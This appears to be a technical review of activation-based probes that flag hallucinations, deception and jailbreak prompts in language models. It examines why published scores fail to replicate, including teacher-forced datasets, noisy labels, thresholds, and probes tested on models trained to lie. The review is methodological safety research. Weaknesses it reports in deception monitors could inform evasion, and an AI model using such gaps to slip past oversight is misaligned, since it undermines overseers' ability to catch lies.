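# Replication and inflated results in activation-based detection of model misbehavior

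## How activation-based detectors work and what counts as replicating one

An activation-based detector is a classifier that takes the internal state of a large language model as input and returns a score for some kind of misbehavior. Researchers have built three main types. Hallucination detectors flag fluent statements with no basis in fact or in the source text. Deception detectors flag statements that the model itself represents as false. Harmful-prompt detectors flag dangerous requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. Researchers hope that the internal state contains evidence missing from the text. For example, when a model confidently writes a false answer, its internal state may still distinguish that answer from a true one.

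Published scores for these detectors are often close to perfect. Whether others can reproduce a score depends on how the designers built the detector and measured its performance, and on what counts as a replication.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to each of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, a study of harmful-prompt detectors, write the step for token t at layer l as

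h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term brings in information from token t and the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term comes from a small neural network inside the layer. The vectors h are the model's activations, also called hidden states. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a 20-token sentence yields 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers.

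A detector needs far fewer than that, so its designer has to choose which to keep. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Wang and colleagues therefore use the last token at the last layer. Another common choice is to average the vectors over the T tokens of a reply, h = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) do in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 hallucination detectors.

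### Building a probe

The commonest detector is a linear probe. Its designer collects texts with labels, y = 1 for the misbehavior and y = 0 for its absence, runs each text through the unchanged model, and stores the vector h from the chosen layer and token. The probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is 0.88. Logistic regression, the usual way to find w and b, minimizes the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training texts, plus a penalty on large weights.

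The penalty matters because the weights often outnumber the examples. One dataset in *PARALLAX* has 500 examples, 400 of them for training, while a linear probe needs a weight for each of the 8,192 numbers in a vector from Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the comparison. With that many weights, a probe can almost always separate 400 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that a probe works, and it has to be tested on examples left out of training.

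Instead of fitting w, a designer can take it as the mean vector of the bad cases minus the mean vector of the good ones, or replace the linear formula with a small neural network. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, searched over all three options and over the model's layers. Probes with the same formula can still be quite different detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier truth and deception probes, which are all linear and differ most in their training data.

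The last step is to set a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Many designers run the probe on a calibration set of harmless examples and choose a threshold that only a small share of them, often 1%, exceed. The obvious threshold, 0.5, often works poorly because scores drift when the kind of text changes.

### Scores that need no labels

A supervised probe requires labelled examples of the misbehavior. Label-free detectors instead compute a score from the geometry of the activations. The best-known example is EigenScore, which *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced to detect hallucinations. It assumes that a model's repeated answers to the same question vary more when the model is hallucinating.

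To compute it, Chen and colleagues sample K = 10 answers to one question and take the last-token vector of each at the middle layer. From these they form a 10-by-10 covariance matrix, which records how strongly each answer's vector varies together with every other. They add a small constant, 0.001, along the diagonal and average the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues:

EigenScore = (1/K) · (log λ₁ + … + log λ_K)

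Suppose there are two answers, and each one's vector has a covariance of 1 with itself. If the answers are identical, the eigenvalues before adding the constant are 2 and 0, and the score is about −3.1. If they are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is about 0. A higher score means more disagreement between the answers and, on the premise, a higher risk of hallucination. The premise fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer with confidence. Chen and colleagues recognized this and tried to reduce such cases by clipping extreme activations.

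A "label-free" detector computes its score without labelled answers, but measuring its performance still requires them. Some detectors work without training or activations. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, sorts methods by the access they require. Black-box methods use only the text, gray-box methods also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, and white-box methods use internal signals such as activations. Probes and EigenScore are both white-box, so anyone who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use them.

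### Measuring a detector

Suppose a deception probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest reply. The three lies and three honest replies form nine pairs. The lies at 0.9 and 0.7 score above all three honest replies, and the lie at 0.4 scores above two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1.0 means every lie scores above every honest reply, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means honest replies tend to score above lies.

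A working detector needs a threshold, although AUROC is computed without choosing one. At a threshold of 0.65, the probe catches two of the three lies and flags no honest replies, so its true positive rate is 2/3 and its false positive rate is 0. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, which here is (2/3 + 1)/2, or 0.83. It weights both classes equally, however many examples each has.

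| Threshold | Lies caught | Honest replies flagged | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The bottom row describes a useless detector with a good AUROC, and something close to it happens in practice. Cooney and colleagues tested one probe on models trained to lie, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary replies. Its AUROC was 0.75 and its balanced accuracy was 0.52. The probe's ranking of replies held some information, but at that threshold its classifications were barely better than chance.

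For monitoring, the most informative measure is usually the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are lies. A detector that catches 90% of lies at a 1% false positive rate flags 90 lies and 999 honest messages, so only about one in twelve flagged messages is a lie. The measure is also unreliable when the detector is tested on few honest replies. Three are too few to establish a 1% rate, and even with a hundred, the threshold depends on a single reply.

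Leakage occurs when the detector or its designers have information during evaluation that they would not have in actual use. A shortcut is a feature, such as length, format or wording, that predicts the label in one dataset but is not the behavior the detector is meant to find. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same sources as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples from other sources.

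### The claims that started each line of work

Research on detecting false statements from activations goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They made most of the true ones by filling a template from a table, and most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row, so that hydrogen's atomic number is given as 34 instead of 1, for example. The detector was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It received the activations at the final token from one of five candidate layers.

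Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic, so that it could not simply learn which statements about cities, for example, are true. Mean accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, against 54% for the same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model. The 71% and 83% figures are for the layer of each model that did best on the test topics. Across all five layers, mean accuracy ranged from 64% to 71% for OPT-6.7B and from 71% to 83% for Llama-2-7B.

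Results were weaker on sentences the model had written itself. OPT-6.7B produced 245 factual statements, which three people checked. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was between 56% and 64%, although AUROC reached 0.76. The network classified about 70% of the statements as true, when just under half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88 for the best layer, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, and they had no explanation for this. GPT-4 judged 84% of the statements correctly from the text alone. The founding paper's claim was therefore fairly modest, and its own tests already showed that the threshold and the best layer did not carry over from one dataset to the next.

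Later papers made stronger claims. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for a linear probe that separates deceptive from honest replies by Llama 3.3 70B. Several papers reported near-perfect accuracy in detecting harmful prompts, and Wang and colleagues obtained more than 98% across models and datasets when they repeated the usual in-distribution test.

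### Five grades of replication

A claim of this kind can fail to replicate in several ways, and they do not mean the same thing.

The easiest check is to recompute the published figures from released scores, which takes only a file with one score and one label per example. A mismatch would reveal a reporting error or a file other than the one used for the paper, but not whether the detector works. A match does not show that the detector works either, because scores inflated by leakage reproduce the published figures just as exactly as sound ones. The scores that Apollo released for the 2025 deception probe reproduce its published AUROCs. Further checks depend on what else the authors release. The package for *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, includes scores, labels and thresholds for recomputing the figures, and stored activations for refitting some of the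 probes. The authors withheld the sensitive prompts, so outsiders cannot extract the activations from text themselves.

Rerunning released code tests whether a result depends on undocumented details, such as a software version or a random seed. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes probes meant to halt attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. In a newer software environment, the stored probe weights gave results within two percentage points of the reported ones for five of seven models. For Mistral-7B, however, the share of 40 attacks halted fell from 82% to 12%. Retraining the probe on the original 90 examples brought the share back to 80%. A failed rerun like this counts against the stored weights, not the method. However, the retrained probe used layer 1 instead of the original layer 11, so the similar result came from a different detector.

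Reimplementing a method from the paper alone tests whether the description is complete. If the results differ, the description may have left something out, the original code may depart from it, or the new code may have a bug, and only comparing the two programs can show which. Cooney and colleagues could match the deception probe's published catch rate only by copying a step in the released code that differed from the paper's description. Reimplementations can also change the method. *PARALLAX* implements SAPLMA as a logistic regression on the last token instead of Azaria and Mitchell's network, so the scores it reports are for a linear variant of the original. Even a faithful copy may give different results if the experimental setup differs. Li and colleagues found that hallucination studies vary in their models, prompts, sampling settings and evaluation rules, so they ran all 16 detectors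 under one protocol.

Applying the method to a new model means training a new detector. A weight vector with 4,096 entries does not fit a model whose activations have 8,192, and even models of equal size do not share a coordinate system. Only the training procedure carries over. Cooney and colleagues used it to train a separate detector for each of 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Failure on a new model would limit the claim to the models in the original study, but would not show that the original result was wrong. Other explanations would need to be ruled out first. The useful layer may be a different one in the new model, or the new model may not know the facts that the labels are based on.

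Testing a probe on a new dataset is closest to real use, but the result is the hardest to interpret. If a probe with frozen weights ranks the new examples no better than chance, it may have learned a shortcut in the old data, or the two datasets may use the same label for different behaviors. If the ranking holds and only the catch rate collapses, the threshold is the more likely cause. If a probe retrained on the new data also fails, then either the activations at that layer do not separate the classes in a way the probe can use, or the labels are too noisy to learn from. In all of these cases, the first paper's in-distribution figure can still be correct. Wang and colleagues, for example, reproduced the high accuracy of harmful-prompt probes, then found that accuracy fell when they tested the same kind of probe on prompts from other sources.

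The following sections take the stages roughly in the order a designer meets them. They start with the dataset, including hallucination benchmarks that contain the answer and labels that do not measure the behavior. They then cover the split between training and test data, with harmful-prompt detectors as the main case, and the choice of layer, token, score direction and alarm threshold. Next they examine how deception probes perform on new datasets and new models, including models trained to lie, and compare activation-based detectors with those that need only the text or the output probabilities. They end with what a detector paper should report and how far the published results hold.

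## Hallucination datasets that contain the answer

The easiest way to get labelled answers for a hallucination detector is to use a dataset with a prewritten correct and incorrect answer to every question. The detector's designer feeds each answer to the model after its question, as if the model had produced it, and stores the activations. Researchers call this teacher forcing, a term from model training, where the model also reads a given text instead of its own output. This method requires no new labels, but the activations for incorrect answers come from a model reading a mistake rather than making one.

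### How a detector can succeed when the model has made no error

HaluEval is a widely used dataset of this kind. Its question-answering part has 10,000 questions, with background text from Wikipedia and correct answers from an older dataset, HotpotQA. ChatGPT was instructed to write several hallucinated answers, and a filtering step kept the most difficult (*HaluEval*, 2023). For example, one question asks which city 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are in. The background text places both in New York City, and the hallucinated answer is a full sentence placing them in Albany.

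A detector could flag that sentence for several reasons. HotpotQA's answers are usually a few words long, so if ChatGPT tends to write whole sentences, length alone separates many of the pairs. If the prompt contains both answers, the activations also reflect the differences between them. Or the activations may encode the contradiction between "Albany" and the background text. This last signal does concern truth, but it is likely to be weakest when the model writes "Albany" itself, because the model has then probably missed the contradiction. HaluEval tests whether models recognize hallucinations in a text they are given. Teacher forcing suits that purpose, but not a detector meant to catch the model's own errors.

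Human-written answers are also worse than the model's own for training a probe. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) trained the same probe once on human-written answers and once on answers the model had generated, then tested both versions on generated answers. With Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, AUROC was 0.61 after training on human-written answers and 0.68 after training on generated ones. Training on generated answers gave better results in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, though often by only a few hundredths.

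### The PARALLAX comparison

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure how much teacher forcing inflates published scores. They ran 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B with six datasets, and a few of those methods on eleven more models with two of the datasets. They class HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical dataset and a legal dataset as teacher-forced, and HaluBench and RAGTruth as live-generated, meaning the model answers freely and its answers are labeled afterwards.

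Their control, TXTEMB, uses no activations. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measures the similarity between the lists for the hallucinated and the correct answer. On HaluEval, it reaches an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for their supervised probe, DRIFT. DRIFT averages the activations over the answer's tokens at four layers between 60% and 85% of the model's depth, takes the difference between each pair of layers, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting 49,164 numbers. When Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

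The comparison also covers published label-free detectors, including EigenScore, HaloScope, MIND (from *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, 2024) and HalluShift (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025). The table lists some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Trained on labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
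| DRIFT | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MIND | no | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HalluShift | no | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| TXTEMB (text only) | no | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |

DRIFT and SAPLMA do well on HaluBench, both averaging 0.88 across the twelve models. Most label-free methods stay near chance on most datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that flaws in the datasets explain much of the field's reported progress.

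The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is their most direct evidence, but the two runs differ in more than the shortcut. Llama's own errors may be subtler than the ones ChatGPT planted, and the new answers needed new labels, which may be wrong. The 0.96 is also uncertain. The main results table gives DRIFT 0.96 on HaluEval, a table of verification checks gives 0.91, and a table of transfers between datasets gives 0.64 for training and testing on HaluEval. If 0.64 is the right figure, DRIFT's score fell by only 0.02 when Llama wrote the answers.

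The shortcut also explains less of the earlier literature than this conclusion suggests. Only six of the 22 methods score above 0.85 on HaluEval, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed or adapted five of those six. The other sixteen score between 0.43 and 0.69, even with the answers supplied. The HaloScope and EigenScore papers tested their detectors on answers that the model had generated, so any inflation in their published scores must come from something other than teacher forcing.

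### Conflicting figures

Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark. But in their results table, PRISM, a supervised probe, scores 0.39, and the activation-variance method scores 0.78. The activation-variance method samples ten answers, measures how much each number in the activations varies between them, and fits a logistic regression to the variances. If its score is correct, RAGTruth is not unsolved. The full table in the appendix also gives 0.78, so a slip in a single table is unlikely, though the figure could be wrong in both places.

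The test set is also small, with only 100 of the 500 RAGTruth examples, about 31 in one class and 69 in the other. By the usual approximation for the sampling error of AUROC, a useless detector would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of such tests. A score of 0.55 is weak evidence that a detector is useless, since one with a true AUROC of 0.65 could easily get it. The score of 0.78 is well outside the range for a useless detector.

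The reported uncertainty on HaluBench looks too small. DRIFT's 95% interval is 0.889 to 0.938, which is about what 500 balanced test examples would give. With 100 test examples, it should be roughly 0.86 to 0.97. Perhaps the interval is based on cross-validated predictions for all 500 examples, but the paper describes a held-out test.

The control has a more basic problem. Its formula is

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(correct answer))

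where tfidf stands for the weighted word counts. This gives one number per pair of answers, while an AUROC requires a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair receive the pair's score, every score occurs once among the hallucinated answers and once among the correct ones, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Comparing each answer with the correct one would separate them, since a correct answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. But that rule would give an AUROC of almost 1.0 on every dataset of pairs, and the control scores 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It would also require the correct answer, which no detector has in use. The formula as printed therefore can't have produced the 0.98. The wording of HaluEval's answers may still give the label away, but a better test would be a classifier trained on the words of single answers and tested on new questions.

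The control's AUROC on HaluBench is 0.77 in the results table but about 0.50 in a figure comparing the two kinds of dataset. The verification checks use the 0.77 value, since they list DRIFT's 0.915 as 0.144 above the control, but the claim that HaluBench is free of the shortcut depends on the 0.50 value.

### Who wrote the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced HaluBench, suggests that the higher figure is correct. HaluBench combines examples from six existing datasets. Four of these, on finance, biomedical research, COVID-19 and reading comprehension, supplied 1,000 examples each. Half of those examples keep the original correct answer. In the other half, GPT-4o changed the correct answer just enough to contradict the source text. Another 900 examples come from RAGTruth, and the remaining 10,000, about two-thirds of the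 total, come from the question-answering part of HaluEval.

HaluBench is therefore mostly a teacher-forced dataset, and a random sample of 500 would include about 330 examples from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list the PASS and FAIL labels of HaluBench's publisher as their label source. Those labels are valid only for the answers supplied with the dataset, so Llama was almost certainly given those answers rather than generating its own. This would explain several otherwise puzzling results. Of the 30 transfers from one dataset to another, the one from HaluEval to HaluBench works best, with an AUROC of 0.725. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods, which they describe as requiring teacher-forced data, scores 0.97 on HaluBench. Performance on HaluBench also levels off after only 20 training examples, which might be enough for a probe to learn a difference in length or style but could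 hardly be enough for it to learn to recognize errors in finance and medicine.

The main positive result in *PARALLAX*, 0.91 on HaluBench, needs the same caution as the HaluEval scores. It is well above the text-only control's 0.77, but that gap means little because the formula can't rank single answers. GPT-4o's small edits leave fewer differences in style than ChatGPT's free-standing answers, so a separate score for those 4,000 examples would be more informative than the overall one.

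RAGTruth contains natural errors rather than planted ones. *RAGTruth* (2024) describes nearly 18,000 responses from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant passages and a model answers from them. People marked every unsupported span in the responses. According to the dataset description in *LUMINA* (2025), the responses came from Llama-2 in three sizes, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of these is among the twelve models in *PARALLAX*, so the probed models did not make these errors. The rerun of HaluEval, with its AUROC of 0.62, therefore seems to be the comparison's only test of DRIFT on answers that the probed model wrote.

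### When a simplified copy of a detector fails

The low scores of the label-free methods are evidence against the original detectors only if the reimplementations are faithful. *PARALLAX* describes at least three of these methods in ways that do not match the original papers.

HaloScope starts from a large set of answers that the model has generated, without labels. Du and colleagues take the last-token vector of each answer, subtract the mean vector, and find the directions v₁ to v_k along which the resulting vectors f vary most. Each answer then receives the score

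ζ = (1/k) · (σ₁(f·v₁)² + … + σ_k(f·v_k)²)

where σ is larger for directions with more variation. The idea is that hallucinated answers lie far from the center along a few main directions. Answers above a threshold count as hallucinated and the rest as truthful, and these provisional labels serve to train a small neural network, which is the actual detector. Du and colleagues chose the layer, k and the threshold with 100 validation examples, so the method is not quite label-free. With Llama-2-7B it reached 0.79 on TruthfulQA, close to the 0.81 of a probe trained on true labels. Using ζ directly, without the network, did worse on all four of their datasets.

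Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as scoring the reconstruction error, which is the part of f that the main directions do not capture. This description omits HaloScope's neural network, and scoring by reconstruction error can also reverse the ranking. For example, suppose the first axis is the only main direction, and take the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), which both have length 5. Their squared projections are 16 and 9, so HaloScope's original score ranks (4, 3) higher. Their squared reconstruction errors are 9 and 16, so the score Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe ranks (3, 4) higher.

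The copy of HalluShift leaves out even more of the original method. Dasgupta and colleagues combine shifts in the model's internal states with the probabilities of the generated tokens, while the copy uses only one minus the cosine similarity between the activations at two layers. Its AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench is also well below chance rather than near it. Reversing the score would give 0.69, slightly more than HaloScope and MIND. Hussain and Kantarcioglu point out such a reversal for their own activation-variance method, whose 0.27 on TruthfulQA becomes 0.73, but not for HalluShift. Their reference list also gives HalluShift the wrong subtitle and names two people as co-authors who did not write it, which raises doubts about how closely they followed the original.

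MIND trains a small neural network on token activations, using labels it generates automatically. The copy creates these labels by applying a threshold to entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. If that threshold sorts the answers poorly, the network learns the wrong distinction, whatever the activations contain. Li and colleagues considered MIND's automatic labels too closely tied to its original setting, so they trained the network on true labels instead. Their version scores between 0.63 and 0.84 on RAGTruth, depending on the model. This suggests that the activations contain a usable signal, but it doesn't show that MIND's own method works, because training on true labels turns it into an ordinary supervised probe.

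A second reimplementation of HaloScope gives some support to the negative result. The version by Li and colleagues keeps the two-stage design and even uses true labels to choose its settings, yet it scores only 0.57 to 0.61 on RAGTruth and about the same on average over up to eight question-answering datasets. But this version also differs from the original. By default it reads the last layer and averages over tokens, whereas Du and colleagues used the last token and found layers 8 to 14 best. HaloScope may be fragile, or it may not work on newer models. To find out, someone would need to run the original code on the original data, then change one thing at a time.

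Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention a rerun in April 2026 with "corrected official code", which they call decisive, but this is hard to reconcile with the simplified formulas in their methods section. Their supervised results also look suspicious. Their linear version of SAPLMA reads the last token at one upper layer, and a variant of DRIFT applies the same kind of probe to averages over the answer at three layers. Both score 0.91 on HaluBench, but on HaluEval SAPLMA scores 0.54 and the DRIFT variant scores 0.95. The difference in tokens and layers might explain this gap, but a bug could also explain it.

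### A probe that works on RAGTruth

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) obtained a very different result on RAGTruth. They had an observer model read the retrieved passages, the question and a finished response without generating any text. They averaged its activations over the response at a middle layer, reduced the average to 512 numbers, and fit a logistic regression to human labels. They trained it on the 15,090 responses in RAGTruth's training split and tested it on the 2,700 in the test split. AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 for four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

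| Study | Who wrote the answers | Labels | Training examples | AUROC of supervised probes on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | six other models | human | about 400 | 0.46–0.47 (SAPLMA, DRIFT) |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | the same six models | human | 15,090 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | the probed model | GPT-4o-mini | 60% of the examples | 0.70–0.78 (SAPLMA) |

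In both of the first two studies, the probed model reads other models' responses, so that can't explain the gap. The amount of training data probably explains much of it. When Rathmayr and colleagues used only 5,000 training responses, with cross-validation, their best layers scored between 0.73 and 0.80. A probe trained on 400 would presumably do worse.

Overfitting would make this worse. DRIFT fits 49,164 weights to about 400 examples. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their own probe, without the reduction to 512 numbers, almost memorized the training data. With the 14-billion-parameter observer, it scored 0.9995 in training and 0.80 on the test split. A larger penalty on the weights worked as well as the reduction. Reading only the second-to-last token gave scores of 0.63 to 0.70, at least 0.10 lower than averaging over the response. The choice of tokens could therefore have hurt the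 copy of SAPLMA, which reads one token, but not DRIFT, which averages. Numerical precision is a weaker explanation. The twelve models in *PARALLAX* ran in 4-bit precision and the observers in 16-bit. Training and testing at different precisions lowered the observers' scores by 0.02 to 0.16, but DRIFT used the same precision for both.

None of these handicaps brought the observers' probes down to 0.47 when the probes averaged over the response. Response length alone, without a model, ranks RAGTruth's test responses with an AUROC of 0.66. Length works on question answering (0.71) but hardly at all on summaries (0.52), so a different mix of tasks in the sample of 500 could remove that advantage. The 0.47 could also come from a fault in the pipeline, such as labels attached to the wrong responses or passages missing from the input. Hussain and Kantarcioglu released their code, so others can check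 for such a fault. Training their probes on the full RAGTruth training split would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of data.

The 0.89 is also somewhat inflated. The six models that wrote the responses hallucinate at very different rates, from 9% of responses for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so a probe can score higher by recognizing which model wrote a response, without checking it against the passages. The best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.857 when it is computed separately for each model and then averaged, and to 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks instead. Each average controls for only one of these two factors, so both probably remain somewhat inflated. Length contributes little, since the AUROC is still 0.881 among responses of similar length. Rathmayr and colleagues report all of these checks. They also report that they chose the reduction to 512 numbers on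 the test split, which they estimate added at most 0.007. A classifier given only the text reaches 0.864 on the same responses.

Training and test responses also share one set of annotation rules, so the probes may have learned what RAGTruth's annotators tended to mark. To address this, Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to HaluEval without retraining. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Question answering is also the part of HaluEval where the wording of the answers is most suspect. If longer answers are more often hallucinated in both datasets, probes that had partly learned length on RAGTruth would score better on HaluEval too. The dialogue and summary scores are probably the better guide to how well the probes transfer.

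A probe on an observer that reads someone else's response can't detect the observer's own errors. It is better understood as checking the response against its sources, and the result on RAGTruth is strong for that task. Evidence on a model's own errors has to come from experiments like those of Li and colleagues, in which models wrote new answers to RAGTruth's questions. SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on those answers across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is clearly better than chance but clearly below the 0.91 it reached on HaluBench's ready-made answers.

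## Labels that do not measure the behavior

Testing a detector on a model's own answers requires a label for each answer. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers label them with an automatic rule, and the AUROC measures how well the detector agrees with that rule. If the rule is often wrong, the score can be too high or too low. Deception is even harder to label because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.

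### How word overlap labels an answer

Hallucination studies usually take their questions from datasets with short reference answers. Many compare the model's answer with the reference using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has c words, the model's answer n words and the reference m words, then

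ROUGE-L = 2c/(n + m)

An answer that reaches a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5, counts as correct, and any other answer counts as a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model gave the right year in a 12-word sentence. Its ROUGE-L score is 2/13, or about 0.15, so the rule labels it a hallucination. When the reference is one word, every answer longer than five words fails the 0.3 cut-off, and every answer longer than three words fails the 0.5 cut-off. Wrong answers can also pass, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

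Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list the labeling rules used to test several well-known detectors. Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with a cut-off of 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and, separately, with a cut-off of 0.9 on the similarity between sentence vectors. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) also uses a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5 to test a newer activation-based score.

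### The same detectors with new labels

Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labeled every answer twice, once using a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which compared the answer with the reference. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without any examples in the prompt, 7.8% of its answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under the judge. At least a third of the answers labeled hallucinations under ROUGE-L were therefore correct by the judge's labels.

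The table gives AUROCs for the two kinds of label. EigenScore measures how widely activations spread across several answers, while eRank and LogDet measure the spread within one answer. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and length-normalized entropy averages a similar quantity over several sampled answers. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups.

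| Detector | Reads | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE | Llama, TriviaQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | activations | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| eRank | activations | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| LogDet | activations | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.604 | 0.509 |
| Perplexity | output | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-normalized entropy | output | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
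| Semantic entropy | output | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Answer length | text | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

Replacing the ROUGE labels lowers every detector's score on Mistral's answers. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the activation-based scores also fall, but the output-based scores rise, so ROUGE had understated how well perplexity and semantic entropy performed there. Averaged over the three datasets, EigenScore falls from 0.817 to 0.656 on Mistral and from 0.763 to 0.686 on Llama.

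The abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%", which refers to perplexity's AUROC falling 26.8 points, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the new, lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 31.5%, and lowers EigenScore's reported drop on the same data from 30.4% to 23.4%. Another table in the paper does divide by the original, ROUGE-based score, so EigenScore's average fall on Mistral is 24.4% in one place and 19.7% in another. The effect is large however it is calculated, but neither percentage is very informative, because a useless detector scores 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity's margin over chance shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084, and EigenScore's shrank by a little more than half.

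Of the 216 AUROCs in the two full tables, 16 are between 0.50 and 0.54 and none is below 0.50. AUROCs that close to chance should fall on both sides of it, so Janiak and colleagues probably reported each score in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. If they chose the direction separately for each kind of label, some of the true drops are larger than reported.

The gap is much smaller when the prompt includes five short example answers, which lead the models to answer in the format of the references. EigenScore's average then falls from 0.760 to 0.694 on Mistral and from 0.761 to 0.746 on Llama, so the inflation depends on how much a model writes. Subtracting Mistral's 20 points from EigenScore's original results would be a mistake, because those results come from other models and a different cut-off.

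### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose that a share a of the answers labeled as hallucinations really are hallucinations, and a share b of those labeled correct really are correct. If the labeling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will have a measured AUROC of 0.78. The distance between each detector's AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the detectors' ranking stays the same.

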